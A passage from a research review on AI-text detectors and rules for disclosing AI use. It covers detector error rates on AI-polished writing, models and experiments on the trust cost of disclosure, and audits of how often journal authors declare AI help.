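For the polished peer reviews that Saha and colleagues tested, the figure was only about 3 per cent. Most of the gap probably comes from the teams' different instructions to the AI. Saha and colleagues told it to preserve the content, whereas Karr and colleagues asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, and didn't limit it to correcting grammar. Karr and colleagues present their result as a stand-in for the editing that many guidelines allow, but some of those guidelines would not allow the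 editing they tested. A rule that permits "polishing" without saying how much could cover either kind of editing.

The same figures can count for or against a detector, depending on the rule. If the rule allows AI to reword a text, Pangram would have wrongly put nearly two-thirds of these authors under suspicion. If the rule forbids it, Pangram would have missed 35.6 per cent of the offenders and GPTZero 62.4 per cent.

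It matters both how much the AI changes and which AI does it. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) asked ten AI models to polish Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier by just 10 per cent. They then ran Originality.ai on every version of 100 of the articles. To check how much each model had changed an article, they calculated the share of all distinct words in the original and polished versions that appeared in both. The table shows 6 of the 10 models.

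| Model that polished the article | Words in common with the original | Flagged by Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 77% |
| Mistral | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 4 | 65% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 | 45% | 88% |

Only Claude kept to roughly what the researchers had asked for, since replacing one word in ten leaves about 82 per cent of words in common. Its light polishing hardly affected the flag rate. Gemma 3, one of the two models behind the paper's headline figure of 88 per cent, had replaced much of the vocabulary. But Mistral and Llama 4 changed about the same number of words as each other, and Originality.ai flagged three times as many of Mistral's versions as Llama 4's. A writer who asks a chatbot for small corrections can't easily know how much it will change, let alone whether a detector will flag the result.

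The exact figures warrant some caution. For each of the ten models, Originality.ai's results were identical at 10 and 25 per cent polishing, even though most models changed more words at the higher setting. One possible cause is an error in entering the articles, which the researchers did by hand.

The Arabic results also show that a detector's accuracy in one language is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Originality.ai flagged 8 per cent of the unpolished Arabic articles, compared with 0.1 per cent of the English passages in the Chicago audit. Two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Smodin, flagged 38 per cent and 80 per cent of the unpolished Arabic articles, respectively.

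Detectors also have trouble measuring how much of a text came from AI. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the software may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. Such errors would hurt a student who used AI to correct a few sentences and help one who used it to write most of the essay.

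Newer software may be better at telling polished text from generated text. According to Pangram's own figures, reported by eesel AI, version 4 labelled 0.01 per cent of AI-polished human writing as fully AI, down from 0.18 per cent for the previous generation. The writing was polished with everyday tools such as Grammarly and Apple Intelligence, which probably changed it less than Gemini changed the abstracts. The figure also excludes polished texts labelled as partly AI, and a teacher might act on that label too. Translation remains a weakness. With version 3.3, Pangram noticed slightly more false positives on human writing that had gone through Google Translate.

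Labels on individual passages deserve even less trust. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a test of Pangram 4.1 on a French journal article that openly quoted many passages by ChatGPT. The detector rated the document 93 per cent human and placed some of the ChatGPT passages in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In another trial, it reclassified unchanged sentences when the text around them changed. These documents are too few to estimate an error rate, but a teacher should hesitate before confronting a student over one highlighted sentence.

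People who intend to deceive can also use software that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. After Karr and colleagues put their AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through one such tool, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than about 4 per cent of them. When Jabarian and Imas used a different tool, GPTZero missed around half or more of the AI passages in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. How well the rewriting works evidently depends on the tool, the detector and the version of each.

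Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is now more likely to be punished than deliberate evasion. Their data support this, but they didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, and a reader might notice any that didn't. Detectors are likely to catch careless cheats and some honest people who didn't think they had anything to hide.

### Human readers

Readers with long experience of a type of essay aren't necessarily good at spotting AI in it, so a teacher who distrusts software may not do well by relying on her own judgement instead. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 application essays each, half of them probably written by humans and half probably by AI, and to rate how likely it was that AI had written each one. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 per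 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

GPTZero also labelled as AI 67.8 per cent of the essays that the officers thought were more likely AI than human. With equal numbers of each kind, that means the officers suspected roughly a third of the human essays. GPTZero's labels served as the answer key, so some of the disagreements may be the detector's mistakes, though probably not many, given its record on the essays from before ChatGPT. On this evidence, a good commercial detector would wrongly suspect far fewer people than an experienced admissions officer.

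Familiarity with chatbots may help people spot AI text more than familiarity with essays does. Jabarian and Imas cite Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), who found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. Jabarian and Imas accept this but point out that there are far too many texts for such experts to read. A university could still ask one or two such readers for a second opinion on the few essays a detector flags, provided they didn't know the detector's result.

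Human suspicion can also do harm without any accusation. The admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for essay quality and for whether GPTZero flagged the essay. The programme didn't run essays through a detector or investigate anyone for using AI. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each essay that GPTZero later flagged was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of similar applicants. Some of that gap may reflect differences between applicants that the researchers couldn't measure. If the officers were acting on suspicion, an applicant who wrote her own essay in a style they distrusted could also have lost marks, without learning why or having any charge to appeal.

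## Models and experiments on disclosing AI use

If authors said how they wrote a text, nobody would have to guess, but a rule requiring disclosure can't make them truthful. The rule could end up burdening mainly honest people, because they may lose marks, customers or respect by disclosing AI use, while people who mean to deceive can keep quiet. Whether this happens depends on how much people lose by disclosing, how much more they lose if they are caught hiding AI use, and how likely they are to be caught.

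### When honesty pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform such as YouTube, which shares revenue with the people who make its content. Each creator can work without AI, use AI and label the result, or use AI and hide it. The model assumes that creators choose whichever option earns them the most, regardless of conscience.

AI makes the work cheaper to produce, but viewers who see an AI label value it at only a fraction *f* of what they otherwise would. This fraction varies between 0 and 1 across creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. If a creator hides her AI use, the platform's software detects it with probability *β*. Viewers then value the work at *f* × *k* of what they otherwise would, where *k* is a further discount factor for the concealment, and the platform may also impose a penalty *p*. If the software misses her AI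 use, viewers value the work in full.

Let *v* be the quality of AI work, on a scale where human work scores 1. Before commission and production costs, which are the same whether or not she discloses, a creator who uses AI can expect:

- from disclosing: *fv*
- from hiding: *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*

Disclosing pays better when

*f* > [(1 − *β*)*v* − *βp*] / [*v*(1 − *βk*)]

So creators do better by disclosing if the audience doesn't mind AI much, or if detection is likely and the consequences of exposure are severe. If exposure brought no extra loss of trust and no penalty (*k* = 1 and *p* = 0), the right-hand side would equal 1, and no creator would gain by disclosing, however good the detector. This is because a creator who hid her AI use would at worst face the same discount that an honest creator accepts for certain.

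This example uses the values in Wu and colleagues' charts. The detector is right 60 per cent of the time, exposure removes a further 20 per cent of the work's value, and the platform keeps 30 per cent of revenue. A video made without AI brings in £100 and costs £50 to make. The example also assumes that AI produces an equally good video for £25, and that one creator's viewers would value it 70 per cent as much if it carried a label.

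| Creator's choice | Expected revenue | Her share | Production cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | £100 | £70 | £50 | £20 |
| AI, disclosed | £70 | £49 | £25 | £24 |
| AI, hidden, no penalty | £73.60 | £51.52 | £25 | £26.52 |
| AI, hidden, £11 penalty | £67 | £46.90 | £25 | £21.90 |

The £73.60 is the expected value of a 60 per cent chance of £56 and a 40 per cent chance of £100. This creator hides her AI use if there is no penalty but discloses it if the penalty is £11.

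If creators' audiences are spread evenly across the whole range of *f*, then without a penalty 51 per cent of creators avoid AI, 26 per cent use it and hide it, and 23 per cent disclose it. A penalty of about £11 is just enough to stop creators from hiding their AI use. Roughly half of those who hid it then disclose it, and the rest stop using AI.

In this model, creators who hide AI use have audiences that mind it more than the audiences of creators who disclose it. They are no less scrupulous, and their work is no worse. Without enforcement, only the creators whose audiences care least about AI use follow the disclosure rule.

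Even a well-enforced disclosure rule costs honest creators money. Wu and colleagues compare such a rule with a system in which the platform asks for no disclosure and labels whatever its detector catches. There, the creator in the table would earn £32.40, because viewers would see a label only 60 per cent of the time. Under the disclosure rule with the £11 penalty, she earns £24. Averaged over all creators, profit falls from £27.40 to £24.50, while the platform's commission rises from £26.80 to £28.10. Wu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit.

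With these numbers, a platform that kept the disclosure rule would choose the £11 penalty on its own. But it would tolerate some hidden AI use once AI videos were about 30 per cent better than human ones, and would drop the penalty once they were about 88 per cent better.

The model leaves out most of the harm to people who use no AI. Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is wrong about human work as often as about AI work, so at 60 per cent accuracy it flags four in ten videos made without AI. They also assume that every creator wrongly flagged wins an appeal at no cost. If each appeal took £10 worth of time, the average profit from working without AI would fall from £20 to £16. Finally, they assume that viewers value every unlabelled video in full, although without a penalty about one in six of those videos was made with AI. Real viewers might instead start to doubt all unlabelled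 work.

An accuracy of 60 per cent is too pessimistic for ordinary prose, since the best commercial detectors catch nearly all undisguised AI text. If detection were 95 per cent accurate, nobody in the example would hide AI use, even without a penalty. But people who intend to deceive are the most likely to use software that disguises AI text.

### What disclosure does to trust

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) measured how much trust people lose by disclosing that they used AI. Participants judged someone who had used AI for a task such as grading or writing a cover letter. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements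 disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), the same researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). People may mind AI more in a dismissal letter than in most office writing, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

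The second group never learned of any AI use. The experiment therefore compares disclosure with AI use that stays hidden, but someone deciding whether to disclose also has to consider what happens if others find out. Ober reports that in the 2025 experiments, trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. In an article for general readers, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

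Whether hiding AI use loses less trust than disclosing it depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure reduces trust in a person by 18 per cent and exposure reduces it by 27 per cent, a figure invented for the example. Hiding then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. A student whose university runs every essay through a good detector may well face a chance that high, but a manager who drafts emails with a chatbot almost certainly doesn't.

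People probably also trust a writer less after she is falsely accused of using AI. Disclosure can't protect a writer who used no AI, because she has nothing to disclose, but it can protect one who used AI as the rules allow. If she has already said that a chatbot edited her essay, the examiner learns nothing new from a flag. If she explains only after the flag, her explanation may sound like an excuse.

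Schilke and Reimann (2026) recommend strongly enforcing any duty to disclose, because otherwise the people who comply are worse off than those who don't. This fits the model. But if enforcement means acting on a detector's flags, it will also catch some people whose AI use needed no disclosure.

### How much the wording matters

According to Ober, trust fell in the 2025 experiments even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

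In August 2023, Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance to support creative projects, began requiring creators to state whether and how they used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) analysed 35,832 projects that ended within a year before or after the change. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of about 130 terms, such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". After the rule, the money raised by AI-related projects fell by 39.8 per cent relative to all other projects, and their number of backers fell by 23.9 per cent.

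Disclosure probably didn't cause the whole drop. Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects from their public descriptions, so many had already told backers about the AI before any rule required it. About 15 per cent of all projects counted as AI-related, but only about 6 per cent of all projects after the rule carried an AI statement. Many of the projects behind the 39.8 per cent figure therefore probably disclosed nothing in the new section. Backers may have been losing interest in AI projects generally, or many weaker AI projects may have appeared. The two groups' funding moved in parallel before the rule, which suggests that earlier trends don't explain the drop but doesn't rule out another change at about the same time as the rule.

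Wang and Liang's four online experiments are better evidence about wording. In each, people read about a real Kickstarter project with one of two versions of its AI statement and rated their willingness to pledge money on a seven-point scale. The results cover 266 people, after the researchers excluded 52 who hadn't noticed the intended difference between the versions.

| What differed in the statement | Willingness to pledge when low | When high |
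|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI use | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Clear detail about the use | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Personal, sincere tone | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Gushing enthusiasm about AI | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Statements about heavy AI use made readers see the creator as less competent. Gushing statements made them suspect exaggerated claims about the technology. The Kickstarter funding data showed the same four patterns. However, every participant saw some disclosure, so the experiments can't show that a well-written statement fully makes up for the harm of disclosing AI use.

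Someone who used AI lightly can reduce the damage from disclosing it by saying exactly what she used it for. But a sincere tone is easy to fake. Wang and Liang had ChatGPT write the contrasting version of each statement, and a dishonest creator could do the same. A form that requires specific facts would give less of an advantage to people who are good at sounding honest.

### Good opinions of AI-edited text

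Readers can like a text that AI helped write. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with expertise in machine learning to rate summaries of research papers from before ChatGPT. Each paper had three summaries: the authors' own, an AI model's rewrite of it, and one the model wrote from the full paper. One group of readers knew which was which, and the other had to guess.

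Summaries that people wrote and AI then edited received the best ratings for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and fully AI-generated ones received the worst. Readers who had to guess how the summaries were written couldn't reliably tell them apart, though they were confident in their answers, and their beliefs about authorship affected their ratings. The AI was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a current model's summaries might be rated higher.

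These results concern the text more than its author, so they are compatible with a penalty for disclosure. Akpinar and colleagues cite Rae (2024), who found that an AI label left trust in a text's quality unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. A scientist could therefore improve her abstract with AI and still lose standing by disclosing it. She then has reason both to use AI and to hide it, even when her use is proper.

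Disclosure doesn't always hurt. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports penalties for news but effects in both directions for advertising. Wang and Liang cite a study of short-video platforms in which disclosure made users more willing to engage if they thought the AI was capable. Perhaps people mind AI use less when they want a good product than when they are judging someone's effort or sincerity, as schools and employers often are.

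### Why people stay silent

Fear of judgement is only one reason people don't disclose AI use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes design sessions with 11 academics who had all used AI in their research. Eight had never written an AI disclosure statement.

Some participants didn't know which uses of AI they had to disclose. The 11 major publishers whose policies Ahmetoglu and colleagues reviewed typically exempt help with grammar and style but require authors to disclose generated text, images or ideas. One professor said of language correction that "it would never cross my mind to declare that", and most of these policies wouldn't require her to. Later in the session she remembered that she had also asked AI for catchy titles. She probably does need to disclose that, but she hadn't thought of it as the relevant kind of AI use.

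Honest people may also forget what the AI contributed. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote and came up with ideas, with and without AI. A week later they often misremembered which ideas and sentences had been their own, especially when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. A research paper can take years, so even a careful author may sign an inaccurate disclosure statement.

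The academics also noted that nobody checks disclosures. One mathematician asked, "If someone doesn't state it and uses AI, how do you catch them?" Editors and reviewers said they relied on authors' word. Some participants worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could hide much heavier use. Wu and colleagues' model doesn't include this kind of understatement, since its creators either disclose AI use or hide it. In practice, understating AI use may be the most attractive choice for a deceptive author, who gets credit for openness while revealing very little.

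In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people in August 2026 about one recent task that felt like their own work despite AI help and one that didn't. The 52 complete responses came mostly from well-educated people who use AI heavily. Willingness to disclose depended less on pride in the work than on what colleagues or clients would think. One respondent's company encouraged AI use. Others would tell colleagues but not clients, or feared that people would assume they had done nothing themselves. Many preferred to explain how they had used AI rather than accept a simple label.

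Among Wei and colleagues' respondents, those most willing to disclose AI use felt they would otherwise take too much credit. One said she would certainly mention AI if it had generated almost everything. This is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that writers see less need to disclose when AI takes the lead. However, the two groups answered different questions, and Wei and colleagues' respondents were volunteers describing their own conduct and may have wanted to appear honest.

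Clearer questions can fix some of the problems with disclosure. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY, an online form that asks authors how much AI helped with each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and then drafts a statement for them to edit. The researchers had 31 academics write statements about their own papers with and without DAISY. The statements written with it were 127 characters longer on average and covered more of what publishers ask for. Authors felt no less comfortable with these statements, even though the statements revealed more.

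A form like this helps people who want to comply but don't know how, though it does nothing about people who lie. The participants were also only practising, and an author might tick fewer boxes when their paper's acceptance is at stake.

### Whether the penalty will fade

People may stop minding disclosed AI use once everyone discloses it. Schilke and Reimann (2026) suggest that people first see AI use as unusual and only then question the user's commitment and sincerity, so fewer people should raise these doubts as AI use becomes ordinary. Their data fit this sequence, but they measured the three judgements without manipulating them separately, so they can't show that one causes the others. They also haven't tested whether the penalty for disclosure shrinks as AI use becomes more common.

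Ober reports that the penalty also appeared among people who knew AI well and used it often, which suggests that familiarity alone is not enough to remove it. A positive view of technology reduced the penalty only slightly.

The penalty for disclosing AI use has evidently lasted for some years, but experiments from different years use tasks and measures that differ too much to show whether it has grown or shrunk. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes research from 2022 in which disclosure reduced trust in AI-written news, and Schilke and Reimann found penalties in 2025 and 2026. Repeating one of the 2025 experiments every year with the same materials would better show whether the penalty is changing.

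Comparing countries gives weak evidence against the idea that the loss of trust from disclosing AI use will fade quickly as use spreads. Lucau and colleagues report that 48.4 per cent of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025, compared with 17.8 per cent of Romanians. Yet Danes rated their trust in AI at 3.8 on a seven-point scale and Romanians at 4.1. Within Denmark, private use rose from 33 to 62 per cent between October 2023 and December 2025, while one index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41. The evidence is weak because people could come to trust a colleague who admits to using AI without coming to trust AI itself.

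Wang and Liang found that backing for AI-related projects on Kickstarter declined over the year after the site made disclosure compulsory, so the rule didn't quickly make AI use acceptable there. One obstacle may be that people who use AI only for small tasks don't think to mention it. Readers would then reasonably take a label to mean heavy use, which they mind most, and the label would keep its stigma even after most people had come to accept light use.

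Hiding could also increase if the discount only partly fades. If every audience's discount halves in the video example, viewers who valued a labelled video at 40 per cent now value it at 70 per cent. Without a penalty, the share of creators who disclose AI use doubles from 23 to 46 per cent. The share who hide it also doubles, from 26 to 53 per cent, because almost everyone who previously avoided AI now uses it. With the £11 penalty, 71 per cent disclose and nobody hides.

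## Audits of disclosure rules at academic journals

Most leading academic journals now require authors to disclose AI use in their writing, and very few ban it. Researchers have counted how many authors comply, and some have run detectors on manuscripts and published papers to estimate how many were written with AI help.

### AI text in cancer research manuscripts

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) from 2021 to 2024. They chose abstracts because they expected authors to use AI most there, and methods sections partly because they had noticed that these can produce false positives.

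Their negative control was the text that the journals received before October 2022.

| Text | Flagged before October 2022 | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 40 of 18,467 (0.22%) | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) |
| Methods sections | 13 of 18,303 (0.07%) | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) |
| Reviewer comments | 4 of 12,908 (0.03%) | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%) |

At the earlier rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 26 of the 2024 abstracts, or 1 per cent of the number it flagged. So nearly all the 2024 flags probably reflect real AI use.

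The detector's scores don't show how many authors broke a rule, because the detector couldn't tell whether AI had generated, translated or edited a passage. The journals allow all three, according to *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the editing company Enago. Authors must acknowledge any editing technology and describe AI-generated text in detail in both the manuscript and a cover letter. An author who made these disclosures complied with the policy, even if her abstract received a high score.

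The association is more lenient about abstracts for its meetings. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require authors to disclose AI that produces new text, but not AI that revises or translates their own words. A scientist who translates her abstract with a chatbot therefore has to disclose this to the association's journals but not to its conference organisers, and she could easily confuse the two rules.

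The detector flagged authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries more than twice as often as other authors. Detector bias can't explain much of this gap, because even if all 40 early false positives came from these authors, they would be far too few to produce it. These authors probably did use AI more. A journal that punished every flag would punish them disproportionately, even though much of their AI use may have been translation or language editing.

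Editors were also much more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI text, wherever its authors worked. They may have disliked the prose, or researchers with weaker papers may have relied more on AI.

### A ban on AI in peer review

In late 2023, the cancer journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviewer comments then fell from 46 to 34. They describe this as a fall of more than 50 per cent, but it is only 26 per cent.

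The percentage might refer to the share of comments flagged rather than the number, but then the journals must have received about 48 per cent more comments in the quarter after the ban than in the quarter before. That is unlikely, since the study's totals imply an average of 1,800 to 1,900 comments a quarter before, during and after 2023. One of the published figures is probably wrong. HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*, a report on the congress where Evanko and Di Natale presented the study, repeats that detections "dropped by half".

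If the counts are right, the ban may have had little effect. Chance would produce a difference at least as large as that between 46 and 34 about one time in five. But detections had been rising before the ban, so even a small fall could mean some reviewers obeyed it. Any effect was brief, because detections averaged 87 a quarter in 2024.

### How many authors disclose

In 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of US medical journals, began requiring authors to answer questions about AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found that authors declared AI use for 2,257 (2.7 per cent) of the 82,829 manuscripts that 13 of the journals received from September 2023 to May 2025. The rate rose from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent over the period. Half of those who declared AI use said it was for language and editing,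 and 8.2 per cent said it was to generate or draft content.

The BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, made a similar question compulsory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that 5.7 per cent of 25,114 submissions over the following months disclosed AI use. Of those disclosures, 87 per cent were for improving the writing.

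AlFayyad and colleagues suspect that researchers under-report their AI use, because 50 to 76 per cent of researchers say in surveys that they use AI in their research. Comparing disclosures with these surveys exaggerates the problem, since a scientist who sometimes searches the literature with a chatbot counts as a user even if she used no AI for the manuscript she is submitting.

He and Bu (2025) report the lowest disclosure rate in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Of the 5,114 leading journals whose policies they classified, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, 2 allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy on it. They then used the words in 5.2 million abstracts to estimate how much AI text each group of journals contained. AI text grew about as fast in journals with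 a policy as in those without one.

He and Bu take this as a sign that the policies have failed to restrain AI use. But nearly all the policies allow AI and ask authors to report it, so AI use could rise even if every author complied. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may be older than their journal's policy.

Their search for disclosures is a more direct test. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they obtained, only 76 (about 0.1 per cent) disclosed AI writing assistance. The disclosure rate reached 0.43 per cent in early 2025, when the estimated rate of AI use was about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies, but 70 per cent of the journals had such policies, so a random set of papers would show about the same share if journals publish similar numbers of papers. The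 policies may therefore have done little to encourage disclosure.

The figure of 0.1 per cent is probably too low for academic publishing as a whole. He and Bu searched mainly methods and acknowledgements sections, and they could download open-access papers more easily than subscription papers. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including some from subscription journals. In that sample, disclosure of AI writing help rose from none before 2023 to 1.1 per cent of articles in 2024 and 3.7 per cent in 2025.

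Most of these disclosures came from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration about generative AI in the manuscript. In 2025, 7.0 per cent of its sampled articles had a disclosure, compared with 1.4 per cent at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar concludes that the overall rate largely reflects where publishers ask authors to declare AI use. Authors at these publishers may differ in other ways, but a specific request for a declaration probably makes disclosure more likely.

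### Why detectors find more AI than authors disclose

For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the AI-text detector Originality.ai on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published from January 2022 to March 2025. The detector flagged 195 as probably containing more than 10 per cent AI text. Only 15 articles disclosed AI help with writing.

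| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed AI writing help | 6 | 9 |
| Disclosed none | 189 | 7,047 |

It would be wrong to call all 189 sets of authors dishonest, because the detector sometimes flags human writing. In the months before chatbots became popular, it flagged up to 2.2 per cent of articles, most of them probably in error. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human articles throughout the study, about 70 of the 195 flagged articles would contain no AI text. By March 2025 it was flagging 11.3 per cent of articles, so detector error can explain only a small part of the recent flags, and almost none of those at the cancer journals.

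Some authors may have used AI but considered the use too minor to report. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but requires disclosure when a tool substantially changes sentence structure. A chatbot that corrects an awkward paragraph often fixes the grammar and restructures the sentences too. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, a reply to a reader, the JAMA Network researchers suggest that authors disagree about which uses they need to disclose.

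Other authors are surely hiding AI use that they know they should declare. *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* (Bradford) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who rejects He and Bu's description of non-disclosure as a cautious approach and says, "I would describe it as a lie." But he also wants journals to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. If the exemption is that vague, some authors who relied on it made an honest mistake.

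Nobody has measured how many authors who fail to disclose AI use are confused and how many are lying. *AI, medical publishing, trust, and safety* (Perlis, 2026) includes a joke pie chart, marked as "not based on real data", that divides manuscripts into "AI use disclosed", "What is AI?" and "Prevaricating". A journal could estimate the real proportions by taking a random sample of authors with flagged, undisclosed text, promising that their answers would not affect their papers, and asking what they had done.

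### What computer scientists expect a disclosure to contain

Disclosure is far more common at some computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, August 2026) reports on disclosure statements from two of them, the machine-learning conference ICLR and the language-processing conference EMNLP. ICLR encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section of the paper, and EMNLP also let them use a submission checklist.

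| Papers | Share disclosing AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals since 2023 | 0.1% | He and Bu |
| JAMA Network submissions, 2023–2025 | 2.7% | Perlis and colleagues |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | Cokyasar |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

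The conference papers are newer than most of the journal papers, and computer scientists tend to be more open about using AI. Even so, the figures show that low disclosure isn't inevitable.

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI use for each of 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing new hypotheses 3.54, translating a paper 3.31 and writing or editing code 2.96. Editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. For any task, respondents wanted disclosure more when the AI did most of the work with little supervision, and less when the author did most of it and checked the output closely.

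Authors mostly disclose the uses that these researchers care least about. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5 per cent mentioned editing the paper and 2.1 per cent synthetic data. This doesn't prove that authors are hiding the more serious uses, since far fewer papers need synthetic data than need editing, but it does mean that a reader learns little from most disclosures.

The statements also left out details that the respondents wanted. Seventy-one per cent expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23 per cent of ICLR statements and 2 per cent of EMNLP statements. Sixty-two per cent wanted to know how people had supervised the AI, but fewer than half wanted the name of the model, which some journal policies require. About half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail that respondents considered least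 necessary.

Ninety-five ICLR submissions included the same statement, word for word, that a language model had polished the writing but had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. Shared authors didn't explain the repetition. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that such statements are performative, meaning that authors include them to satisfy a rule rather than to inform anyone. Some of the 95 may still be accurate, since polishing is the most common use of AI that authors report.

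Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors state which important tasks they used AI for, which they did without it, and how they checked the results. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks that scored at least 3.5 in a survey, recommended for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional for the rest. Authors would not have to declare that a chatbot fixed their grammar. But the respondents disagreed widely about many tasks, and they were volunteers who may have had unusually strong opinions about disclosure. Other fields would need their own surveys before setting such cut-offs.

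### Punishing authors who don't disclose

A missing disclosure is poor grounds for punishing an author. An editor has to show that the rule required the author to report AI use, and the detector at the cancer journals could show only that AI use was likely. At a journal that exempts light editing, an editor who relied on the detector would wrongly punish many authors.

Journals can punish even authors who disclose their AI use. *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* includes a journal policy that lets editors ask authors who used AI for their prompts and the AI's output. The journal may reject or retract a paper if the author failed to disclose AI use or can't supply the output. An author who disclosed her AI use but deleted her chats could therefore lose her paper, though editors would probably never have asked for the chats if she had hidden her AI use. Journals that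 want these records should tell authors before they start writing.

Disclosure is even less useful for enforcing a ban. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA now tells authors not to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor with AI. Perlis and colleagues had found that authors were more likely to declare AI use in letters and opinion pieces than in research articles. Under the new rule, anyone who declares generating a letter with AI admits to a breach, so future declarations will probably be a less reliable guide to what authors do.

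Journals would have a stronger case against an author who falsely answered a precise question. Authors can interpret "Did you use AI?" in different ways, but "Did AI write or reword any sentence in this abstract?" leaves less room for an honest mistake. If an author answers no and an AI detector flags the abstract, the editor has a good reason to ask for drafts or an explanation.

### Learning from authors who do disclose

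Disclosures are more useful as information. They can reveal AI use that a detector misses. For example, nine *JAMA Network Open* articles disclosed AI help but were not flagged. An editor can also learn from them what the AI did, which a detector can't show. A reviewer can then check AI-written analysis code more carefully and disregard AI use that only corrected the English.

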